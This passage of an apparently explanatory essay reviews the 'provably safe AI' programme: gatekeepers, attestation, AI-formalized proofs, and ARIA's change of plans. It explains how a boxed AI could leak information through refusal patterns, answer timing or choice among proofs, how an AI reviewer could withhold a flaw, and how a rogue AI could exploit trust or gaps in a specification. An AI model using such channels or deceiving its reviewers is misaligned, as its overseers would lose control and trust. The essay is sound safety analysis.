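
Hatfield-Dodds says the 2023 paper would require DNA synthesis machines to verify formally that whatever they make is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that such a proof would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

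Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. They had assumed that a body such as a biosafety board would draw up a whitelist. A gatekeeper in the machine checks each order against the list and rejects any that is not on it, so it does not have to predict what a sequence would do in a person's body.

The record supports him only in part. One example in the 2023 paper is a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much narrower than a proof of safety for humans, though it relies on a list of forbidden sequences instead of permitted ones. But the broad version does appear in the 2024 paper, which Omohundro signed. Dickson quotes its passage on keeping "the risk of harmful applications" of a given sequence below a conservative bound.

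Ammann's proposal lies between the two. A screening program would check only whether a virus made from the sequence could enter human cells, without trying to predict illness. It would reject the sequence unless the model rules out entry. She accepts that this would block some helpful gene therapies, and that her full plan, which includes stockpiling knowledge of how to neutralise each threat, is too hard for current technology.

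The whole-body simulation argument succeeds against the demand for a proof that DNA is safe for humans, but not against the whitelist. The whitelist is difficult because the board has to judge the biology by ordinary means, and researchers constantly need sequences that nobody has approved yet. Hatfield-Dodds asks how anyone would specify safety for a biology lab without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on both genetic engineering and biosecurity.

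Ammann's screening does not require simulating a body, but the dispute about sound models still applies to it. If the model wrongly clears one dangerous sequence, the guarantee fails. Dickson also notes that a sequence can do harm in more than one way, so a proof about infection would not rule out other dangers. Of the three versions, only the whitelist looks feasible with present knowledge, because its proof does not involve any claims about biology.

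### What a correct answer can hide

Ammann's remedy for hidden messages is a proof that the answer is unique, which leaves the AI only the choice between answering and declining. That choice conveys at most one bit, however long the answer is, but over a hundred questions the pattern of answers and refusals could carry up to a hundred bits.

The remedy limits what the AI can communicate, but the answer can still be harmful. If someone asks for something dangerous and the specification does not exclude it, the only correct answer is dangerous.

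When a problem has many acceptable solutions, people can add tiebreakers. A delivery company might ask for the shortest route, then for the one with the fewest turns among equally short routes, and finally for whichever comes first in alphabetical order. The last rule always leaves exactly one route, but asking for a single best answer makes the proof harder. A checker can confirm that a route is shorter than 500 kilometres by adding up the distances, but to prove that it is the shortest, the AI has to rule out every alternative, and there are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips through twenty towns. Good algorithms avoid checking them one at a time, but for many problems of this type nobody knows a method that is always fast.

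A commenter on Ammann's post pointed out that information can also leak through side channels, such as how long an AI takes to answer a question or how much energy it uses. If an observer can distinguish 1,024 different delays, the timing of a single answer can carry ten bits. A gatekeeper could release every answer at a fixed time, but its designers have to think of each such channel in advance. Researchers who study the AI's internal workings open another channel. The proof itself is also a channel, because a theorem usually has many proofs and the AI can choose among them, so only the checker should read it.

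Nobody knows how many bits a person can safely receive from a hostile superintelligence. The same commenter suggested separate limits for different periods, arguing that 1,000 bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than 1,000 bits in a year.

Another commenter, who had done part of a PhD on generating programs automatically, asked whether the proposal means using such AIs only for tasks with provably correct and unique solutions and, if so, what fraction of economically valuable work that covers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), a podcast interview, reports Dalrymple's later estimate that 5 to 12% of GDP could eventually run on such solutions, with as many as fifty tiebreakers to make an answer unique.

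Even 5% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion a year is over $5 trillion. But the remaining 88 to 95% would have to do without superhuman AI or use it without this protection. Hatfield-Dodds expects strong pressure to use it unprotected, since he doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He adds that people can easily turn a system that only answers questions into one that acts, by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and then taking it. Omohundro replies that the AI should accept only formally specified problems and return only proved solutions. This would work for an AI behind a gatekeeper, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to install a gatekeeper.

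### Is this the machine in the proof?

In Necula's scheme for proof-carrying code, the recipient checks the proof against the code they received. The buyer of a DNA synthesizer cannot do the same because, as Dickson points out, they have no straightforward way to know that every wire and transistor matches the design in the proof, or that the machine has no backdoor. The user of an online chatbot has even less evidence. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspections. AI companies would probably refuse them, and the inspectors' access would create security risks.

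Ammann proposes using cryptography to link the proof to the machine. In the usual method, called attestation, a chip holds a secret key that never leaves it. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with the key. A remote user can verify the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one in the proof. If anyone has changed the software, the fingerprints will not match. The company may not have to reveal its secrets, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it.

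The user still has to trust the chip, since a thief who extracts the key can sign anything. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want hardware that detects physical tampering and erases its keys. This could stop an intruder who opens the device, but not a manufacturer who built in a backdoor.

Some attacks do not require opening the device. Omohundro himself brings up Rowhammer, in which a program accesses the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. He thinks a full solution will probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. A proof that a device resists every attack is therefore also a proof about the physical world, and it needs a model of everything an attacker could do. Attestation makes the problem smaller because inspectors could concentrate on one standard chip instead of a whole data centre, but they would still have to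 inspect that chip.

### A bet on a lock

In August 2024, Omohundro and Goldhaber published a list of projects that includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt the project, or that any attempt would fail.

A lock-picker can often feel when a single pin is in the right position, and so solve the pins one at a time. With five pins and ten possible heights for each, this takes at most 50 tries, compared with up to 100,000 without that feedback. Omohundro suggests separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that the accessible part reveals nothing about the correct key. A proof that the lock can't be picked would still depend on how picking is defined. One commenter asked about a key-shaped device with adjustable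 cuts and pressure sensors, and another thought that finding a solid definition was a large part of the difficulty.

Goldhaber accepted the bet, staking $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design with a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically, or if fewer than three consistent copies of the lock exist.
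- If the lock exists by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the lock-pickers may study it in advance.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone produced the lock, each man gives half his stake to charity.

A member of the team behind LessWrong, the forum where they made the bet, agreed to settle disputes.

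At these odds Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is about 9%. By April 2025 he put that chance below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. In early December 2026, with less than four weeks to the first deadline, there was no sign of a qualifying lock and the bet appeared to still be open. Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win it.

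If he wins because nobody tried to build the lock, that is weaker evidence against the approach than a failed attempt would have been. Omohundro had declined to bet for this reason, saying that such projects should happen, not that they would. When Hatfield-Dodds called the whole framework "vaporware", Goldhaber answered that it was less than a year old and that ARIA and others were funding projects to test it. Still, a lock requires no model of human minds or biology, and its physics is much simpler than a power grid's. If its advocates cannot point to a verified lock more than two years after proposing one, they have little basis for confidence about harder cases.

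## AI learns to prove, and the advocates change their plans, 2025 to 2026

Nobody has built the unpickable lock, but Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would take over the work of finding formal proofs came true quickly. By autumn 2026, teams of AI agents were writing longer formal proofs than people ever had. Mathematics offers the cleanest test of whether this reduces the work of human reviewers, because a theorem needs no model of the physical world.

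### Three theorems and their reviewers

When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and he took about a year to close it. In 2024 mathematicians began to formalize the proof in Lean and expected the work to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents finished it in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines, over five times as many as in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, only occasionally told them what to do next. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project, and the successful team shared a map of which theorems depended on which. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents later reproduced the result with general tools. Anthropic's *Introducing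 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a time of 30 hours.

The checker verified every step from Lean's three standard axioms. People still had to judge whether the agents had proved the right statement. This was easy because the theorem fits on one line and Mathlib already had a version of the statement, which a program confirmed matched the agents' version. Kevin Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog and started the human effort, also reviewed the result. Mathematicians had long accepted Wiles's proof, so the formal version removed little doubt about the theorem.

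The classification of finite simple groups is a harder test. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, too much for any one reviewer. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many small slips and 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial deviation concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in a published argument and proved the step by another route.

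It could not do the same for the 5,600 lines of definitions, one line for every 7,700 lines of proof. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's agents could prove the theorem. The reasoning is presumably that if the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, were wrong, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that the list is complete would then be false, and no proof of it would pass. But this would not catch a definition that also admitted groups that don't belong, because the list would still be complete and the proof would still pass.

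Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The result was new, and five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross reviewed the proof before releasing it. They mainly checked whether its definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 9 November, after about two weeks, they announced that they would put the proof online (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*).

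Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. The review found that at first it did not, because the formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory.

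A proof of this kind of theorem shows that an object meeting a list of conditions exists. If the list is too short, the wrong object may also meet it, and even a flawless proof does not show that the right one exists. OpenAI's construction passed the stronger tests the committee wrote and turned out to be the right object, but the theorem OpenAI first offered could not have shown this. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, a problem that proof checkers do not detect.

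Other gaps between a paper and its formal proof are easier to spot. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the proof covers the main theorem.

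In all three cases, people did not have to read the proof because the checker had verified it. Reading it would have been by far the largest part of the review. The remaining work ranged from comparing one line with a library to two weeks' work by five specialists. The amount depended on how hard it was to say what the theorem should state, and had little to do with the length of the proof.

### Vericoding

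Mathematicians usually know which statement they want to prove. Programmers seldom start with one, which makes software the harder case.

Tegmark uses the term "vericoding" for having AI write a program from a formal specification, along with a proof that the program meets it. He contrasts this with vibe coding, in which someone describes a program in plain English and accepts whatever the AI writes. He reported in *Provably Safe AI* in November 2025 that the success rates on his group's vericoding benchmark were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year on an easier task, in which people supply the program and AI only has to prove it correct.

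The differences between languages may partly reflect the tools. Dafny hands many proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean users usually have to supply more of them. The figures are surely out of date. The models did worst in Lean, but AI agents used Lean to write the enormous proofs of 2026. Formalizing a known theorem is, however, a different task from writing a program and proving it correct.

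A low success rate would not make vericoding unsafe, because the checker rejects the failures. If an AI succeeds on 27% of tasks, its user knows which programs have a proof and can run the AI again on the rest. An ordinary coding assistant that is right 82% of the time may be more useful, but its user does not know which programs are wrong.

Tegmark said his group was also verifying Signal, which he expected to become the first formally verified messaging app. A real app is a better test than a benchmark, since other people designed it without a proof in mind and it has to run on ordinary phones. The value of the result would depend on what the group chose to prove. A proof that the app never sends an unencrypted message would be valuable, but it would not stop spyware on the phone from reading the screen.

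Some evidence suggests that verified software holds up outside the laboratory. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attempts to hack systems that included a manned helicopter, as Ammann notes in the second version of *Safeguarded AI*. She adds that formal proof has historically scaled poorly to larger systems, which AI may now change.

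### The specification becomes the hard part

As proving takes less effort, the specification accounts for more of the work and more of the risk. In Ammann's words, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

A firewall illustrates the problem. Power grids and water systems once sent commands over dedicated wires, and many now use the internet. Suppose an engineer asks for a firewall that lets a command reach a substation only if the control room has signed it. A firewall that blocks everything meets this specification, so the engineer adds a requirement that every signed command get through. A firewall that delivers each command an hour late would still pass, so the engineer adds a time limit.

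An attacker can still record the signed command that opened a circuit breaker on Monday and send it again on Friday. The firewall lets it through, as the proof guarantees, because the control room signed it. To prevent this, the specification must also require that each command take effect only once. Even that wouldn't protect against someone who steals the control room's key. A proof checker would have accepted a correct proof for each of these specifications, so only someone thinking about how substations work would have noticed the gaps.

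ARIA is funding tools meant to bring up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions while people write or audit a specification. Given the engineer's first draft, such a tool might show the firewall that blocks everything, so that the engineer can decide whether it would be acceptable. The Yang–Mills committee did something similar by hand when it wrote its stronger tests. In a March 2026 paper on Ammann's reading list, S. K. Lahiri calls "intent formalization", the step from what people want to a formal statement of it, a grand challenge for reliable coding.

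Some of the choices are political, such as how high a risk of blackouts is acceptable, and the people affected will disagree. ARIA therefore also funds research on how groups can deliberate about such limits and combine their preferences.

Using AI for this work again raises the question of whether the AI can be trusted. An AI reviewing a specification could report nine omissions and withhold a tenth, and a proof checker would not detect the missing one. Ammann acknowledges that the value of AI assistance depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. One of the open questions she lists for the programme is whether it should assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

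### ARIA changes course

The first version of ARIA's programme had earmarked £18 million, nearly a third of its budget, for machine learning. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition for that funding shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the skills a dedicated team was supposed to develop would soon appear in commercial models anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. When a colleague asked why they did not stop the competition, he quickly agreed to do so.

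His forecast was right about theorem proving within a year, since the model behind the first Fermat proof was general-purpose. But the machine-learning team was also supposed to show that a certified controller could outperform uncertified rivals, at least in simulation. Success in mathematics does not show this, so the objection that provably safe AI cannot compete remains unanswered.

The money went to tools for modelling and proof, which ARIA will release as open source. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their models on them. A proof has to cover every case, so it gives a training signal that is harder to cheat than a set of tests, which an AI can learn to pass without solving the problem. But if the specification is too weak, training would reward the AI for exploiting whatever it leaves out.

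Ammann's thesis of May 2026 sets out the new plan in full. She thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and wants to make society more resilient instead. The programme will start with cybersecurity, because AI is making attacks easier and because results come faster there than in physical engineering. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration had been a formally verified firewall. The programme still plans to work on control of power grids and supply chains, but later.

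The original plan was meant to restrain powerful AI itself, while the new one aims mainly to strengthen the things that a hostile AI or person might attack. On this point the programme has moved closer to critics such as Hatfield-Dodds.

Much of the new plan concerns infrastructure. One project aims to create a common language for models that combine software, physics and uncertainty. Another is a database that accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof and lets many AI agents work on separate copies at once. It would also store certificates, compact objects that imply a property and are much easier to check than to find. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system, much like its stored energy. If the number falls by at least a tenth at every step, from every state, the system must settle down. People may be unable to write such a function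 by hand for a power grid, but AI can train a neural network to serve as one, and a checker can then test whether the number always falls.

Ammann argues that today's proof tools are designed for people and that teams of AI agents need something different. The Fermat project partly supports her, since the agents succeeded only after switching to Prove2Me, a platform designed for collaboration on large proofs. The project also shows that others are already building such tools around Lean, so ARIA's database will have to offer more than coordination.

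The programme ends in late 2027 and has so far produced mostly theory. In a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple described a document of several hundred pages on mathematical modelling, planned for September, and an early version of the proof database, which is called Kolm and is meant to exchange results with Lean. Outsiders could not yet try anything for modelling the physical world, but he thought the work was on schedule to deliver useful tools by the end of 2027. In May 2026 the tools were fully funded, while ARIA still had money to allocate for applications. The plan's main claim, that people can use these methods on systems that matter, is therefore still untested.

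### Dalrymple changes his mind

By the time of the interview, Dalrymple had left ARIA and Ammann was running the programme. Dalrymple still thinks people could use the method to keep a superintelligence in a secure container for another 20 or 30 years and safely extract solutions to narrow problems, provided they can reliably audit the specifications and each problem has a single correct answer.

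He also defended world models by arguing that the best scientific theories are short, even though the best engineering designs are incomprehensibly complicated. A proof that a power grid is safe might be far too long for anyone to read and still rest on assumptions that the scientific community as a whole can just about understand. He imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing those assumptions with help from AI. The model would only have to support proofs of statements such as that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, not predict the weather years ahead.

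Neural networks could be used in such proofs. The equations for fluid flow are hard to solve, but if a network produces a candidate solution, anyone can calculate how closely it satisfies them. But a close fit does not always mean an accurate solution. For a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its size (x′ = x), a mismatch of at most 0.001 in the equation can lead to an error of 22 in the solution after ten units of time. A proof would also have to bound this growth in error, which is difficult for chaotic systems.

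What he has abandoned is the expectation that the world will agree to use the method. From 2022 to 2025 his plan assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt it or something equivalent. He gave several reasons for changing his mind:

- **Chips.** Reuters reported in late 2025 that China had a large secret project to replace the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. Even if it fails, he argues, China's leaders have enough reason to believe in it that a general slowdown is no longer a viable bargain.
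- **Perceived danger.** Governments and companies would cooperate readily if they all believed that the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more. In his view, the perceived risk has been falling since about 2024.
- **Time.** In 2022 he estimated that the method would take five to ten years. To prevent the deployment of an extremely dangerous superintelligence, he now says, it would have to be ready already.

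In his original thesis he hoped for a stag hunt, in which joint restraint is the best outcome for both sides. He now thinks some players would rather race than see everybody slow down. That is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides at least prefer joint restraint to a race. If he is right, better verification would not produce an agreement, because distrust is no longer the main obstacle. He allows that a major accident could change those players' preferences. He also thinks a narrower US–China deal, allowing only vetted organisations to use the most capable models, is feasible.

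Dalrymple now expects both rogue AIs and a larger number of well-behaved ones. The well-behaved AIs could form a coalition against the rogues, "but only if they can actually prove things to each other". Proofs would let one AI accept another's software or factory design without trusting the sender, much as an operating system accepts proof-carrying code. His example is a factory with a proof that it can make only protective masks, so nobody needs to worry that it is making drones.

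Such proofs would help with joint projects, but an AI could not use them to tell which partners are well behaved. A checker accepts a valid proof from anyone, so a rogue AI could also deliver verified software and then use the trust it gained to do something that no proof covers. The coalition would need other evidence about its members' motives.

Dalrymple's optimism rests on evidence of that other kind. He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5%. His estimate was above 70% in 2022, according to the episode's introduction, which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote. For years he had tested each new model for signs of wisdom and found none, until Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 gave answers that impressed him. He concludes that models can come to perceive something real about what is good. The introduction notes that they may instead have learned to imitate what wise-sounding people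 approve of, which would lead to the same answers.

He concedes that his evidence is "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer" it to others. He suggests that people hold long, curious conversations with the models and judge for themselves. But Tegmark and Omohundro had wanted proofs because a hostile superintelligence could fake evidence of good behaviour, and a persuasive conversation would probably be among the easiest evidence to fake.
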